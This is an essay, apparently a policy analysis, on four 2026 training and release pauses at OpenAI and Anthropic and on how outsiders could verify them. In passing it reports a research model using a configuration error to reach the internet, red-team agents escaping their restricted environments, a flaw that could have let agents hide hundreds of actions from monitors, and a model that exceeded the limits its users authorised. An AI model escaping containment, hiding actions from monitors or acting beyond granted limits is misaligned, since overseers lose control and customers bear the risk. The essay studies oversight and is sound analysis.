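Anthropic had promised for years to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company removed that pledge from its responsible scaling policy in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work between August and November, so a promise to pause turned out to be a poor guide to what companies would do.

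| Pause | What triggered it | What stopped | What continued | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | The attack on Hugging Face | Some reinforcement learning, including the largest planned run | Sales of existing models | The largest run restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI, September | A research model got onto the internet | Training of the most capable models and their use of tools inside the company | Security testing by AI agents | Training resumed on 1 October |
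| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns after internal tests | A public release planned for October | Sales of earlier models | OpenAI cancelled the October release |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to the company | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research and product launches | Planned for January, or later if safety work falls short |

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for another ten days.

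The September pause is the best documented of the four. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then blocked internet access more strictly and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and resumed training 11 days after stopping.

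This pause had a clear task, and other people benefited from it too. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression program used by a great deal of web software. Its developers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing that it was a security problem, but they released a new version only after OpenAI told them about it. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly cite this as an example of AI strengthening defences.

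It also shows why the exceptions to a pause matter. OpenAI found the flaws by running capable agents and telling them to escape, which is close to the behaviour that had caused the pause. It could not have tested its repairs this way if it had switched off every capable model. Lawmakers ordering a halt would have to decide whether to allow such tests, and somebody would have to make sure that companies didn't call their ordinary research a test.

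OpenAI's cancellation of the GPT-6.1 Astra release was a different kind of restraint. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits its users had authorised. The cancellation protected customers and anyone their agents might have harmed, but it did not in itself prevent OpenAI's staff from using the model. Anthropic had also held back a release. Amodei said the company kept its Mythos model from the public from February to June and probably gave up much of a lead of several months.

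### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's six-week delay is the only one of the four that did not follow a particular failure. Amodei said the company had found no security incident and had no credible concern about one. It wanted to protect its weights better and improve alignment before training a stronger model. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had meanwhile moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, was moving more than 100 others, and had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems.

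Both sides can cite that number. A company with 18,000 flaws had a good reason to stop and repair them. But it had also trained several generations of frontier models while the flaws were there, and Amodei says AI is now finding similar numbers across the industry.

Most of Anthropic's work continued during the delay. UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* says research and development continued on a smaller scale. The company was also postponing the launch of some models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and had delayed full internal use of an advanced model to run more tests. But it had released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November.

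Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland gives the measure much less weight, and his model puts the resulting delay to dangerous capabilities at only a few days. METR's figures also make six weeks look short. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that did nothing for six weeks would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92. The estimate is uncertain, but even at the low end of its range, 1.3 times, the company would make about 60 weeks' worth of progress.

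Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, less than two weeks after they had begun trading. Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so nobody can say how much of the rise was due to the essay. Still, investors did not seem to think the delay would do the company much harm. In October the company had warned them that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

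The prospectus that contained this warning also seemed to rule out much restraint. In thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz reads it as saying that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would not slow frontier development alone, and that its business would lose to rivals if it did not use AI to improve AI. A month later Amodei announced the delay and a 14-day waiting period without asking any rival to match them. So competition leaves room for some restraint, contrary to what some opponents of a slowdown assume. But these cases don't rule out the possibility that competition prevents delays longer than a few weeks.

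These pauses are also weak evidence about a general halt. OpenAI could end its September pause once it had closed the holes its agents found, but nobody has a similar list of repairs that would make superintelligence safe. Both companies kept earning money from their existing models. Neither stopped long enough to lose its researchers or build up a large stock of unused chips, so the fears of Belrose and other critics about long pauses remain untested. The pauses are better evidence for the kind of rule Westover and Lifland want, which would slow particular activities and leave others running.

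### Who could check

Nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date. Tech Trenches therefore objects that the company's own documents are the only evidence of the plan and the delay, and that outsiders won't see when pretraining begins. The company also decides for itself when its safety work is good enough.

The prospectus makes an outright invention unlikely, because it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" and a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. Even Tech Trenches believes that something was postponed. Outsiders can't tell how much the decision changed, since large engineering projects often start late. If the new clusters would not have been ready before Christmas anyway, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks.

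OpenAI's pauses were hard to check in other ways. The company announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, so for three weeks the public could not have known that the pause had ended. By then, METR and Redwood Research had reviewed some of its internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI said it had repaired every weakness that affected the safeguards on its products, but the two organisations said they had not verified the repairs.

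The cancelled release is the easiest case for outsiders to check, because customers would notice if GPT-6.1 Astra went on sale. Supporters of deployment rules rarely mention this advantage. The public can see less of a pause the more it restricts research inside a company.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, and Amodei says they have started work at Anthropic. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes the commitment but says the companies are not giving evaluators the full access of an employee, because they want to protect their intellectual property. METR met the same obstacle when it spent eleven weeks at Anthropic reviewing the company's speed. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

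Some checks would not require a company to reveal its methods. For example, it could tell an evaluator in advance when each large training run was due to start and how many chips it expected to use, and the evaluator could later compare the plan with the computing records. To check the 14-day wait, the evaluator would need records showing which jobs used the new model and what they were for. Tech Trenches found no promise in the essay to keep or publish such a log.
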